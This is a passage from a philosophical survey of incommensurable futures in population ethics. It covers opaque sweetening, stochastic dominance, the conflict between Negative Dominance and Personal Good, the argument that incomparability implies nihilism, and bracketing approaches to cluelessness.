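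Arrhenius and Stefánsson agree that this improves on Parfit's proposal but see problems with it. If all but a few permissible preferences favour an option, it seems plausible that we ought to choose it. We could then restate the argument in terms of choice, and each choice would take us a step closer to an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living. Arrhenius and Stefánsson also present another argument for the Repugnant Conclusion, which relies on weaker assumptions than Quantity. They argue that Hájek and Rabinowicz can resist it in a principled way only by treating inequality as extremely bad. Hájek and Rabinowicz would then have to say that one population is not worse than another of the same size, even though everyone in the other is better off than anyone in the first. That violates the Pareto principle, and the case for a neutral range depends on this principle, since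 we used it to conclude that Cain's world is better when his welfare is 3 rather than 1.

### Persistence and exchange rates

If an extra person adds at least some fixed positive value at every acceptable neutral level, enough extra people will outweigh anything else. The comparison can stay unsettled however many people are added only if some acceptable levels give an extra person zero or negative value, or if there are acceptable levels that make her value as close to zero as we like.

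The same is true of friendship and discovery. M contains 100 units of friendship and 60 of discovery, and S contains 60 of friendship and 100 of discovery. If a unit of friendship is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of discovery, S needs more than 40 extra units of discovery to be better than M. If a unit of friendship could be worth up to 1,000 units of discovery, S needs more than 39,960. If there is no upper limit, no amount of extra discovery is enough, because a unit of discovery could be worth arbitrarily little friendship.

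The acceptable rates can't include zero unless we change our definition of "better". If some acceptable rate gave discovery no weight, adding a discovery to a future would not raise its score at that rate, so the future with one more discovery would not be better at every rate. We could instead say that a future is better if it scores higher at some acceptable rates and lower at none, as Thornley does.

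Few people who hesitate between M and S would accept rates this low, since most would give up one unit of friendship for 60 units of discovery. Low rates are much easier to defend for extra people because, according to the intuition of neutrality, a new person's happiness gives us no reason to create her. So a persistent failure of ranking is more plausible when two futures differ in how many people live than when they differ in what those people do.

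## Choosing between gambles over futures

We cannot choose M or S directly, because wars, inventions and the unforeseen side effects of our acts help determine which history follows from a policy. A policy therefore gives us a lottery, a set of possible futures with a probability for each. If M and S had numerical values, we could average them to compare lotteries. If they are incommensurable, we need another method, and two natural ones conflict.

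### Hare's sugar case

Suppose a fair coin will decide which future we get, and we must choose a policy before the toss. Let S+ be S with a small improvement, just as M+ is M with a small improvement.

| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | M | S |
| Sweetened | S+ | M+ |

Small improvements don't make M and S commensurable, so S+ is not better than M, and M+ is not better than S. If the coin lands heads, Sweetened brings S+ and Plain would have brought M. If it lands tails, Sweetened brings M+ and Plain would have brought S. So we know in advance that Sweetened will not bring a better future than Plain would have.

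But Sweetened seems clearly better if we compare the overall chances. Plain gives a 50% chance of M and a 50% chance of S, while Sweetened gives a 50% chance of M+ and a 50% chance of S+.

Caspar Hare raised this puzzle in *Take the sugar* (2010). It is called "opaque sweetening" because the options are like closed boxes. We know which box contains the extra sugar, but not which of the two main prizes it also holds. Hare asks what a rational person may prefer. To apply this question to value, we can suppose that this person prefers better futures and has no preference between incommensurable ones. Hare notes that having no preference in this sense can feel like "tortured ambivalence".

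Comparing overall chances leads to the principle of stochastic dominance. One lottery stochastically dominates another if, for every possible outcome X, it is at least as likely to bring something at least as good as X, and for some X it is more likely to. According to this principle, the dominating lottery is better. In an example from Francis and Gustafsson's *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), one gamble pays $4 on heads and $2 on tails, and another pays $1 on heads and $3 on tails. The second gamble pays more on tails, but the first is still the one to choose, because it offers the same chances of larger sums. Sweetened stochastically dominates Plain in the same way.

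Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz think we should compare the policies by the overall chance each gives to each outcome, and so choose Sweetened. Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield think we may compare the policies state by state, where a state is a way the coin could land. On their view, it is reasonable not to prefer Sweetened.

### Is it enough that no state favours the sugar?

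One argument for the state-by-state view appeals to what we would prefer if we knew more. Someone who knew how the coin would land would not prefer Sweetened, whether it was heads or tails. It seems reasonable to defer to our better-informed selves.

Francis and Gustafsson reply that we can't always defer to our informed selves. Suppose a fair coin is tossed, and one policy brings M+ on heads and M on tails, while another does the reverse. Once we knew how the coin had landed, we would not be indifferent between the policies. But before the toss we should be indifferent, since both offer the same chances of the same futures. Similarly, someone who can bet on heads, bet on tails or not bet knows that her informed self would prefer one of the bets to not betting, but it may still be irrational for her to bet.

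Schoenfield's argument is that what ultimately matters is the future we end up with, and Sweetened cannot bring us a better one than Plain would have. Francis and Gustafsson think this goes wrong if it treats a state as neutral whenever neither outcome is better. Consider three policies and three equally likely states:

| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | M+ | S | M |
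| Blue | M | M+ | S |
| Green | S | M | M+ |

Red has the better outcome in state 1, and its outcomes are incommensurable with Blue's in the other two. If those two states are neutral, Red is better than Blue. By the same reasoning, Blue is better than Green because of state 2, and Green is better than Red because of state 3. The ranking would then be circular. Doody avoids the circle by claiming only that we may choose Red over Blue, not that we must prefer it. Francis and Gustafsson think his reasons for permitting the choice are also reasons for the preference.

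They suggest looking instead at what counts in favour of each outcome. M has more friendship and S has more discovery. Plain and Sweetened give us the same chances of each, so neither good favours Plain overall, and the improvements favour Sweetened. The state-by-state view leaves this out because it compares the futures only all things considered.

Francis and Gustafsson also have a direct argument for taking the sugar. They start from an assumption that the state-by-state view gives us no reason to doubt. Let R be the future of war and misery, with less of every good than either M or S. If a gamble brings M in one state and R in another equally likely state, it shouldn't matter which state brings which. The same is true of S and R. Now consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

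| Gamble | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | S | R |
| 2 | R | S | M |
| 3 | S | R | M |
| 4 | S | M | R |

Each gamble differs from the next only by a swap of R with M or with S. Francis and Gustafsson assume the Sure-Thing Principle, which lets us ignore any state where two gambles have the same outcome. So each gamble is exactly as good as the next, and by transitivity gambles 1 and 4 are equally good. These two differ only in that M and S are swapped between states 1 and 2, so it also doesn't matter which state brings M and which brings S. Plain is therefore exactly as good as a policy that brings S on heads and M on tails. Sweetened improves on that policy in both states, so it is better than Plain.

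To resist this argument, defenders of the state-by-state view must reject transitivity, the Sure-Thing Principle or the assumption about M and R. As Francis and Gustafsson point out, the assumption about M and R involves no incommensurable outcomes, so rejecting it would leave very little of our ordinary reasoning about chances. The argument makes a strong case for taking the sugar, although it will seem weaker to someone who is already unsure about transitivity where comparisons are incomplete.

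### Ann, Ben and a single coin

Those who take the sugar may hope to accept both stochastic dominance and incommensurable outcomes. In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney and colleagues challenge this combination with a two-person version of the case. They retitled the paper *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* in 2025.

Let *a* be an artist's life and *b* a banker's life, each described in full, and suppose they are incommensurable. Let *a*+ be the artist's life with a small improvement that leaves it incommensurable with *b*. We have to choose between two lotteries that affect only Ann and Ben:

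| Lottery | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Ann | *a* | *b* |
| Split | Ben | *b* | *a* |
| Shared | Ann | *a*+ | *b* |
| Shared | Ben | *a* | *b* |

In the Split lottery, Ann and Ben always end up with different kinds of life. In the Shared lottery, they both become artists or both become bankers. Tarsney and colleagues rely on two principles about choosing between such lotteries.

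**Negative Dominance.** One lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second.

The **Personal Good** principle applies when each person is as likely to exist in one lottery as in the other. Under this principle, one lottery is better overall if it gives someone a stochastically dominant chance at a good life and everyone else chances that are at least as good.

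Negative Dominance is much weaker than the state-by-state view. In the sugar case, Sweetened might bring S+, which is better than the S that Plain might bring, so Negative Dominance allows Sweetened to be better. In general, it is consistent with stochastic dominance. The reason for accepting it is that a preference for a lottery should come from something the lottery might bring. If no possible outcome of one lottery is better than any possible outcome of another, it is hard to see what could require us to choose the first.

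Personal Good extends the Pareto principle to choices under uncertainty. It implies nothing about how to compare existing with never existing. It also allows for many attitudes to risk, since cautious and adventurous people can both accept stochastic dominance.

The two principles conflict over Ann and Ben:

1. If *a* and *b* are incommensurable, then so are two outcomes that differ only in whether one person has *a* or *b*. An outcome in which one of them is an artist and the other a banker is therefore incommensurable with one in which both are artists, and with one in which both are bankers.
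2. Slightly improving Ann's life when both are artists does not change this.
3. So no possible outcome of the Shared lottery is better than any possible outcome of the Split lottery. By Negative Dominance, the Shared lottery is not better.
4. The Split lottery gives Ann a 50% chance of *a* and a 50% chance of *b*. The Shared lottery gives her a 50% chance of *a*+ and a 50% chance of *b*. Ben's chances are the same in both. By Personal Good, the Shared lottery is better.

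Someone might reject step 1 because they value variety or equality. Valuing variety favours the Split lottery's outcomes, so it only strengthens the case for step 3. If they value equality, we can add the improvement to the Split lottery instead. Personal Good then favours the Split lottery, even though its outcomes are less equal.

### "Not worse" and "at least as good"

Step 2 faces a more tempting objection. When both are artists, Ann has *a*+ and Ben has *a*. If the Split lottery lands heads, Ann has *a* and Ben has *b*. Ann is better off in the first outcome, and Ben is not worse off, since *a* and *b* are incommensurable. The first outcome therefore seems better.

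Hedden (2024), in *Parity and Pareto*, explains why we should resist this thought. The Strong Pareto principle says that one outcome is better than another if it is better for someone and *at least as good* for everyone else. Many famous authors write "not worse" instead of "at least as good". The two phrases are equivalent if all lives can be ranked. If some lives are incommensurable or on a par, "not worse" gives a stronger principle, which Hedden calls Super-Strong Pareto. He argues that this principle is false because it leads to a circular ranking.

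Suppose that the columns in the table of the three coloured policies are people rather than states, with *a*, *a*+ and *b* in place of M, M+ and S. In each comparison of two policies, one person is better off under one of them, and each of the other two has a life under that policy that is incommensurable with their life under the other. Nobody is worse off, so Super-Strong Pareto makes Red better than Blue, Blue better than Green and Green better than Red.

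Hedden connects this distinction with influential arguments about population ethics and collective action. It also matters for comparing different goods within a future. In *Dimensions of value*, Hedden and Muñoz defend a Strong Pareto principle for several kinds of value. Under this principle, something is better overall if it is better in one dimension and at least as good in all the others. A future with more friendship than M and at least as much of everything else would then be better than M. But the principle would not imply that a future with more friendship and a different, incommensurable kind of art is better than M.

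### From lives to whole futures

The argument about Ann and Ben also applies to adding people whose welfare is in the neutral range. Let *b* be never existing, and let *a* be a life in that range. In the Split lottery, exactly one of Ann and Ben will exist. In the Shared lottery, either both will exist or neither will.

Suppose that the range runs from 0 to 10, that *a* is a life at level 5 and that *a*+ is a life at level 6. As before, we subtract a neutral level from each person's welfare and add up the results:

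| Neutral level | Split, either way | Shared, heads | Shared, tails | Shared, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 11 | 0 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 10 | −5 | −9 | 0 | −4.5 |

Neither outcome of the Shared lottery is better than the Split lottery's outcome at every neutral level, but the Shared lottery's average is 0.5 higher at every level. If we compare lotteries by these averages, we satisfy Personal Good and violate Negative Dominance. Tarsney and colleagues observe that a related theory by Gustafsson does the same.

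They also extend the argument to whole populations. In their example, two distant regions of space each have enough people to live the lives in M or those in S. The Split lottery makes one region like M and the other like S, and the coin decides which. The Shared lottery makes both regions like M, with one person slightly better off, or both like S. As with Ann and Ben, Personal Good implies that the Shared lottery is better. Negative Dominance rules this out if changing one region from M's lives to S's always produces an incommensurable outcome, whatever the other region is like.

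That is a strong assumption. Tarsney and colleagues need it to hold only for some pair of populations, and they can't think of any plausible theory with incommensurable outcomes that avoids the problem. But M and S may not be such a pair. Someone who thinks variety makes a future better might say that one region of each kind is better than two of the same kind. She would then prefer the Split lottery's certain result, contrary to Personal Good. This objection doesn't depend on incommensurability, though, since she would have it even if she could rank every future.

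The argument also describes an outcome only by who exists and how their lives go. Some admirers of S think a great discovery makes a future better even if it benefits nobody. They can doubt Personal Good, because a policy might improve everyone's chances yet leave the future with fewer discoveries. The result is therefore most troubling for people who care about futures only for the sake of those who live in them.

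### Giving up Negative Dominance

Tarsney and colleagues think rejecting Negative Dominance is the most natural response for a believer in incommensurability. Francis and Gustafsson support this response with an example. A job comes with a choice of two packages. The plain one pays $160,000 a year with 35 days of holiday. The mystery one is a fair coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. On average, the mystery package offers $150,000 and 30 days, which is less of both. Someone who values each extra dollar as much as the last, and likewise each extra day, might reasonably prefer the plain package, even if she doesn't prefer it to either result of the toss. Her preferences would violate Negative Dominance. Francis and Gustafsson think the principle gives too much weight to overall rankings and leaves out the goods that make outcomes worth preferring.

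Lederman defends the principle with his example of Mira and her marbles and matchsticks. In what he calls the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of her two hard trades she makes. On heads she gives up two marbles for four matchsticks, and on tails she gives up two matchsticks for four marbles. The game looks like a good deal because on average it gives her an extra marble and an extra matchstick, but the average leaves out the fact that she will gain one good only by losing the other. Lederman finds it bizarre that someone who was stuck over both trades, and who has no special liking for coin tosses, should find it easy to choose a toss between them.

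Mira has some reason to like the game, however. If a marble is worth less than two matchsticks, she gains from the trade that gives her matchsticks. If a marble is worth more than half a matchstick, she gains from the trade that gives her marbles. So at any exchange rate, at least one of the prizes is better than what she has, though she can't say which.

Tarsney and colleagues turn this kind of thought into a weaker principle. They consider all the complete rankings that respect what we already accept about betterness, such as transitivity and the Pareto principle. One lottery is better than another only if, on each of these rankings, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. In Ann and Ben's case, a ranking on which *a* is at least as good as *b* favours the outcome where both are artists, and a ranking on which *b* is better favours the outcome where both are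 bankers. The weaker principle therefore allows the Shared lottery to be better.

It is especially attractive if hard comparisons are vague, because each complete ranking is then one way of making "better" precise. It is less attractive for Raz, who thinks it is simply false that either life is better or that the two are equal. He would need to explain why rankings he regards as mistaken should matter to the choice.

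The state-by-state view implies Negative Dominance, so giving up Negative Dominance means giving up that view too. Schoenfield, Doody, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield would then have to give up their position on the sugar case.

### Lederman's theory without Independence

Lederman has developed a theory that allows incommensurable options and keeps Negative Dominance but gives up Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory. Suppose a coin decides whether we play a game or receive a fixed prize. According to Independence, if we replace the game with one that is at least as good, the arrangement will be at least as good as before.

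To see why Independence is a problem, suppose that Mira values each extra marble equally and each extra matchstick equally, and has no attitude to risk as such. She will then be indifferent between keeping what she has and an even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks. The same is true of marbles. By Independence, she is also indifferent between keeping what she has and the plain version of this game, which we play with a four-sided die:

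| Roll | Plain game | Improved game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | gain 4 matchsticks | gain 4 matchsticks |
| 2 | lose 4 matchsticks | lose 4 matchsticks, gain 4 marbles |
| 3 | gain 4 marbles | gain 4 marbles |
| 4 | lose 4 marbles | lose 4 marbles, gain 4 matchsticks |

The improved game is better than the plain one, so Mira should prefer it to what she has. On a roll of 2 or 3, she gains four marbles and has an even chance of losing four matchsticks or none, which is as good to her as losing two matchsticks. On a roll of 1 or 4, she gains four matchsticks and has an even chance of losing four marbles or none, which is as good to her as losing two marbles. By Independence, the improved game is therefore exactly as good as the Hard Game. So Mira should prefer the Hard Game to what she has, even though she prefers neither of its prizes to what she has.

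Lederman once thought it obvious that Mira needn't like the Hard Game. This argument convinced him that there was a real puzzle, because it involves averaging only one good at a time. His theory keeps a weakened form of Independence, and he proves that the theory is consistent. Its drawback is that it rules out comparing lotteries by their expected value at every acceptable exchange rate, since that method always satisfies Independence.

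The theory does not fully escape the problem of Ann and Ben either. Lederman's proof assumes that we can completely rank amounts of each single good. If the goods are the lives of different people, every life has a place on one scale, so incommensurability can arise only when we weigh one person's interests against another's. According to Tarsney and colleagues, if the lives themselves are incommensurable, the conflict between Negative Dominance and Personal Good returns under plausible further assumptions.

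### Giving up Personal Good

Bader, who noticed the puzzle about Ann and Ben independently, says he would give up Personal Good. Some egalitarians already reject it. Suppose one coin toss will give two people either a welfare of 1 each or 0 each. Another will decide which of them gets slightly more than 1 and which gets 0. Each person's prospects are better in the second lottery, but it guarantees an unequal result, so an egalitarian could reasonably prefer the first.

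This worry doesn't help much with Ann and Ben, because we can restate their case so that the Shared lottery always treats them equally. We make one of the Split lottery's outcomes slightly worse instead of improving one of the Shared lottery's. A more general doubt is whether a chance of a good life is itself good for someone. Ann gains nothing from the life she would have had if the coin had landed the other way, so perhaps only the actual results should count.

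Personal Good also leads to trouble when there is no limit on how many people might exist. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery with a 1/3 chance that only one person will exist, with a welfare of −1. There is a 2/9 chance that she will have a welfare of 1 and two more people will exist at −1, a 4/27 chance that these three will all have 1 and four more people will have −1, and so on. Anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a good life, but the total welfare is certain to be −1. If we reverse all the signs, anyone who exists has a two-thirds chance of a bad life, and the total is certain to be 1. By Personal Good, the first lottery is better than the second, even though its total is certain to be lower.

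The example involves no incommensurable lives, so it gives us a reason to doubt that Personal Good and Negative Dominance are both true without exception. It doesn't show which of them fails in the case of two people and one coin. Tarsney and colleagues note that none of these objections to Personal Good is obviously connected with incommensurability. Someone who gives up Personal Good only to keep *a* and *b* incommensurable has to say that a choice can improve one person's prospects, leave everyone else's unchanged, and still not be better, which is hard to accept if people are what we care about.

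### Accepting a complete ranking

The remaining option is to conclude that *a* and *b* are commensurable after all. Tarsney and colleagues present their results as support for this conclusion, though they recognise that others may prefer to give up one of the principles. Unlike the argument from comparative words, their argument doesn't depend on how we use "better".

Someone who thinks "better" is vague already accepts this conclusion, so she can keep both principles as long as she doesn't read Negative Dominance as requiring an outcome that is *definitely* better than another.

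Accepting the conclusion would also help greatly in ranking policies. Tarsney and colleagues prove that, on some further assumptions, a complete ranking of outcomes gives us a complete ranking of lotteries with finitely many outcomes and rational probabilities. The proof relies heavily on Personal Good. They divide each lottery into equally likely states and replace each outcome with an equally good one, so that nobody exists in more than one state. Then they move everyone into a single state. Each person has the same chance of the same life as before, so by Personal Good the new lottery is exactly as good as the old one. We can then compare two lotteries by comparing the two huge populations that result.

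But it is odd for principles about gambling to settle how an artist's life compares with a banker's. We would expect principles about lotteries to depend on the value of lives instead. Infinite populations are a further problem. Results by William Zame and Luc Lauwers show that, on fairly weak assumptions, a ranking of infinite outcomes must either be incomplete or have no finite description, in which case no finite being could know it.

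Lederman, a co-author of the paper, has also argued for incompleteness in *Pareto for the People* (2025), a talk on joint work with Jeremy Goodman. The talk gives a new argument that some possible situations are not ranked against each other. The argument is compatible with a complete ranking of people's wellbeing levels and doesn't need populations of different sizes. It relies instead on a particular understanding of the idea that moral betterness is impartial. If it succeeds, ranking lives like *a* and *b* isn't enough to avoid all incommensurability.

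### Policies that lead towards M or S

Suppose again that M has 100 units of friendship and 60 of discovery, and S has 60 of friendship and 100 of discovery. One policy makes M more likely, and another makes S more likely. If every exchange rate from 0.5 to 2 units of discovery per unit of friendship is acceptable, neither policy is better, whether we give up Negative Dominance or Personal Good. If only one rate is correct, one policy is better or they are equally good, but we may not be able to tell which.

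The responses differ more when there is a compromise available. Suppose we could be certain of a future with 75 units of each good, or toss a coin between M and S:

| Value of a unit of friendship | M | S | Compromise | Coin toss, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 110 | 130 | 112.5 | 120 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 | 150 | 160 |
| 2 | 260 | 220 | 225 | 240 |

Neither M nor S is better than the compromise at every rate, but the coin toss has a higher average at every rate. Someone who gives up Negative Dominance and goes by these averages should choose the toss. So should someone who accepts a complete ranking and maximizes expected value, even if she has no idea which rate is correct. In Lederman's theory, and in any other that keeps Negative Dominance and allows M, S and the compromise to be incommensurable, the toss is not better, so a society could reasonably choose the compromise.

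If a hundred isolated civilizations each faced this choice, choosing the compromise every time would be hard to defend. They would have 7,500 units of each good in total. If each tossed a coin instead, they would have about 8,000 of each, and about a 99% chance of having more of both goods than under the compromise. But a single civilization gets only one toss. It will live in M or S rather than their average, and its members may prefer neither to the compromise.

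## Whether incomparable futures would leave every act neither better nor worse

Few people will ever choose between M and S, but almost every act changes the future. If you drive to the shop, you delay the drivers behind you. Some of them will conceive at a slightly different moment, so different children will be born, and those children will affect who is born after them. In *Incomparability Implies Nihilism*, the blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog uses this "ripple effect" against incommensurability, arguing that if some of the goods we affect are incommensurable, nothing we do makes the world better or worse.

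### From a trip to the shop to nihilism

Bentham's Bulldog imagines a machine that is about to create a person called Jon. If you drive to the shop, which would benefit you slightly, the machine will create Fred instead. Suppose that creating Jon and creating Fred are incommensurable. The benefit of the trip is then only a small improvement on Fred's side, so driving is neither better nor worse than staying at home. Real trips replace far more people, and the argument generalises:

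1. Nearly every act replaces a vast number of future people and goods with others.
2. Many of the replacements are incommensurable with what they replace.
3. Such an act is better than its alternative only if it also brings a benefit large enough to make up for the replacements, and the benefit needed grows in proportion to their number.
4. Ordinary acts, including saving a life, never bring a benefit that large.

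If one replacement needs a benefit of 50 units, a million replacements need 50 million. This resembles the greediness that worried Broome, except that the number of people doesn't have to change.

Bentham's Bulldog thinks the problem also arises for people who don't judge acts by their consequences. Suppose you call your mother because you love her. Saving ten people would be much better than calling her if it had the same effects on who is born later. But if saving ten people is not better than doing nothing, calling your mother can't be better than doing nothing either. He finds this incredible and concludes that careers, spouses, experiences and people's existences are never incommensurable. He exempts goods beyond our influence, such as infinite populations or the worlds that God might create.

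### Does the benefit needed grow in proportion?

Step 3 is true if the replacements mostly favour the same good, or if each has its own exchange rate. But random replacements that share one rate mostly cancel out, so an act that causes a hundred trillion swaps between friendship and discovery needs a benefit of about 6 million units on average to be better, not 75 trillion. A trip to the shop still falls short of that, as does saving a life unless a life is worth millions of units. So the argument can work even if the benefit needed doesn't grow in proportion to the number of replacements.

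The argument has more trouble with effects that we can compare. Bentham's Bulldog sets these aside because they average out to nothing in expectation. But the incommensurable replacements also average out if driving is as likely to replace an artist with a scientist as to do the reverse. We should treat both kinds of effect the same way, by comparing either the futures that would actually result or the chances of each.

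If we compare actual futures, most acts make the future better or worse. The futures with and without the trip will usually differ in their totals of both friendship and discovery. If those differences are random and the exchange rates between the two goods range from 0.5 to 2, the trip would make the future better about 40% of the time, worse about 40% of the time, and neither about 20% of the time. Most acts would make the future neither better nor worse only if there were many goods that needed separate weights.

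Even if every two futures could be ranked, saving a life would make the future worse almost half the time if its unforeseeable effects are much larger than its foreseeable ones. James Lenman raised this objection to consequentialism in 2000. Anyone who wants to say that saving a life is good because of its consequences must therefore appeal to the chances of better and worse outcomes, whether or not they think all futures can be ranked.

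### Setting aside what we cannot foresee

One reader of the post showed how probabilities might make driving better than staying at home. Suppose happiness and suffering have no precise exchange rate. Ten minutes of each is neither better nor worse than no experience, and an eleventh minute of happiness doesn't change that. Still, eleven minutes of happiness with ten of suffering is better than ten of each. If driving and staying at home are equally likely to have any given unforeseen effect, those effects add the same expected amounts of happiness and suffering to both. Driving also brings one foreseeable minute of happiness, so it is better.

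This reasoning favours taking the sugar without ignoring the unforeseen effects, which cancel because they are equally likely on both sides. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Katie Steele makes a similar point with a cyclist choosing between a direct route through the city and a greener one. The cyclist has no idea how either route would affect the people she meets, or the people they go on to meet. She can't ignore these effects, because they might outweigh a clear advantage of one route. But she may be indifferent about them, because any chance effect of one route could just as easily follow from the other.

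Bentham's Bulldog objects that if pressing a button would switch a huge number of incommensurable goods and also give a child a lollipop, the lollipop should not decide whether to press it. That seems right if we know that the button replaces M with S. But if pressing and not pressing give the same chances of M and S, the lollipop is the only difference between them.

Lenman also finds it strange to call an act good in expectation while knowing that it will not turn out to be good. An essay answering him, *consequentialism and cluelessness*, points to cases that Frank Jackson described. In the best known, a doctor must choose among three drugs. One would partly relieve the patient's illness. Of the other two, one would cure him and the other would kill him, but she can't tell which. She knows that the mild drug is not the best treatment, yet she should prescribe it. The parallel is imperfect,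 because the mild drug does turn out better than one of the others, while the trip may turn out no better than staying at home whatever happens. But the Negative Dominance principle of Tarsney and colleagues allows the trip to be better, just as it allows us to take the sugar.

### Learning about one effect

Suppose it is 1 pm and you plan to drive at 2 pm. At 1:30 someone will tell you one of the trip's effects, for example that Mary, a neuroscientist, will exist instead of Steve, an artist. Once you know this, driving will no longer seem better, because the small benefit doesn't outweigh the exchange at every acceptable rate. So if you think at 1 pm that driving is better, you know you will stop thinking so. This conflicts with the intuitive but disputed principle, often called reflection, that if you know you would believe something with better information, you should believe it now.

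The news changes the verdict only because it describes one replacement without the others that might balance it. If you learned at 1:45 that the trip would also replace a neuroscientist much like Mary with an artist much like Steve, the two replacements would cancel out and driving would again be better. The verdict at 1:30 is therefore a poor guide to what you should think at 1 pm. Still, at 1 pm you have a reason to avoid the news, since hearing it might lead you to stay home and miss the benefit. People who rank every outcome and maximize expected value never have such a reason to refuse free information.

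Bentham's Bulldog also asks how much we must know about an effect before it counts, and whether the first letter of someone's name would be enough. The answer depends on how much the information changes the probabilities. Suppose the trip itself is worth 0.1 units of discovery, and a unit of art is worth between 0.5 and 2 units of discovery. The trip will also either replace one unit of art with one of discovery or do the reverse. On average, driving is better at every exchange rate in that range as long as the probability of losing the art is between 40% and 55%. The first letter of a name would rarely move the probability outside those limits.

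However, small biases add up. If the trip makes a hundred trillion replacements, driving stops being better once each replacement is biased towards discovery by more than about one part in two thousand trillion. So we can call the trip better only if we have reason to think the chances balance almost exactly.

### If the world is governed by chance

Derek Shiller gives such a reason in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, although he doesn't discuss incommensurability. He starts from Lenman's story of a bandit, Richard, who spares a pregnant woman, Angie, a century before the birth of Jesus. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Hitler. If history follows fixed laws, sparing her led to Hitler's crimes. If many events are genuinely chancy, sparing her only made those crimes possible, and someone much like Hitler might have been about as likely to appear if Richard had killed her.

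Shiller compares this with putting the three of diamonds on top of a pack of cards and then shuffling. Where the card started doesn't affect which card we are likely to draw. He also imagines two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. We start with one coin and switch to the other whenever a toss lands against the current coin's bias. The hundredth toss matches the first coin's bias a little under 51% of the time.

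This helps only if history works like the shuffle, and Shiller argues that it does because there are so many more possible histories than kinds of history. He supposes that a million societies can each change their main features every year for ten thousand years, choosing from ten billion combinations. This gives 10 to the power of 100 billion sociologically distinct futures. But if seven billion people each shuffled one pack of cards, there would be about 10 to the power of 469 billion possible orderings. If each ordering led to a different history, there would be an enormous number of histories for every kind. Driving leaves one huge set of histories open and staying at home leaves another. If neither act favours any particular kind, the two sets will contain nearly the same proportions of each kind, just as two very large random samples from one population do.

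If Shiller is right, the trip and staying at home offer practically the same chances of every kind of future, so the benefit of the trip can decide between them. There would also be no single future that would have followed from staying at home, so the actual future would have no definite alternative to be incommensurable with. But the argument depends on chance being part of the basic laws of nature, which remains uncertain. It also covers only routine acts. Shiller accepts that some special acts do shift the chances of different kinds of future, and longtermists look for those acts.

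### Ignorance and bracketing

Ignorance of consequences differs from incommensurability because more evidence could in principle remove the ignorance. But ignorance can block a comparison in a similar way when the evidence supports only a range of probabilities.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two charities. One saves a child from malaria, which is worth 10, and the other grants a sick child's wish, which is worth 1. Future people get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The chance that resources run out is 30% if we fund the wish, but somewhere between 30% and 80% if we save the child. The expected value is then 6 for funding the wish and between −60 and 15 for saving the child, so neither donation is better.

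Kollin and colleagues propose to "bracket" the effects that we can't assess, which leaves 10 against 1 in favour of saving the child. In the bottom-up version, we leave out each person for whom the comparison is indeterminate and add up the effects on the rest. This can go wrong. Suppose that option A gives Ann 1 and gives either Ben or Cara 10, but we have no idea which of them. Option B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 to whichever of Ben and Cara would get nothing under A. B's total is certain to be higher, 20 against 11. But it is indeterminate which option is better for Ben, and likewise for Cara, so the bottom-up version leaves them both out and favours A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a top-down version, which looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined comparison is determinate. Here all three people form such a group, so this version favours B. *Bottom-Up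 Bracketing* (2026), by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially, has since defended a person-centred form of the bottom-up version.

Neither version is easy to apply to the trip to the shop. Most of the future people who would exist if you drove would not exist if you stayed at home, so we can't ask which option is better for them. Kollin and colleagues suggest comparing regions of space and time instead. Bracketing can also rank options in a circle, and they reply that the ranking may be about what to choose, not which option is better. If so, bracketing could justify saving the child without showing that this makes the world better.

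### Nihilism, or fewer choices that matter

Another reader accepted much of the argument but denied that it leads to nihilism. They argued that if incommensurability is common, most choices have less moral importance than we thought, which could be a reason to revise our beliefs about morality rather than our values. This reply is partly right, since M and S would still be better than R, the future of war and misery. But if only actual outcomes mattered, and ripple effects made them incommensurable, murder would be as neutral as saving a life. Few people will accept that, so a defender of incommensurability needs either the appeal to chances or some reason for action that doesn't depend on the whole future.

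Anthony Di Giovanni (2025), in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing*, takes the second course. He was a co-author of the bracketing paper, and here he brackets moral outlooks instead of people. What he calls a normative view combines a moral theory with standards for forming beliefs and making decisions. His rule works as follows:

1. For each pair of acts, find the largest groups of views that, weighed together, favour one act over the other. A group is largest if adding any further views would leave it without a verdict.
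2. If every such group favours the same act, that act beats the other.
3. Rule out any act if some alternative beats it and also beats everything that it beats.
4. If each remaining pair has a single largest group and the margins of victory can be put on a common scale, choose the act with the greatest total margin over the others. Otherwise, any remaining act is permissible.

Suppose you give 90% of your weight to an impartial consequentialism that yields no verdict on kicking a puppy, because you can't tell whether the kick would make the far future better. You give 5% to following your conscience and 5% to a consequentialism that sets aside the far future. The kick is wrong on both of these views, and including the first view would leave you with no verdict, so you follow the other two. Di Giovanni is concerned with ignorance about which future is better, but a view on which all the resulting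 futures are incommensurable would also yield no verdict.

The rule also answers the argument about calling your mother, which assumes that the reasons for calling her have to be weighed together with the unrankable effects on the future. Under metanormative bracketing, love and duty can settle what to do when the impartial view doesn't rank the options. But the result can depend on how we divide an outlook into views. In one example, an engineer discovers a dangerous flaw and can either leak it to the press or report it internally. Both acts are permissible if we treat her outlook as two views, but only one is if we split the same outlook into four. Under the rule, the reason for saving a life would also no longer be that it makes the future as a whole better.

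### Acts that still make the future better

Someone who thinks that M and S are incommensurable can still say that an act makes the future better in prospect, meaning that it improves our chances at every acceptable exchange rate between goods. Suppose M has 100 units of friendship and 60 of discovery, S has 60 and 100, and R has 10 of each. An act that lowers the probability of R by one in a million, and splits that probability equally between M and S, adds 70 millionths of a unit of each good on average. That is an improvement at every rate.

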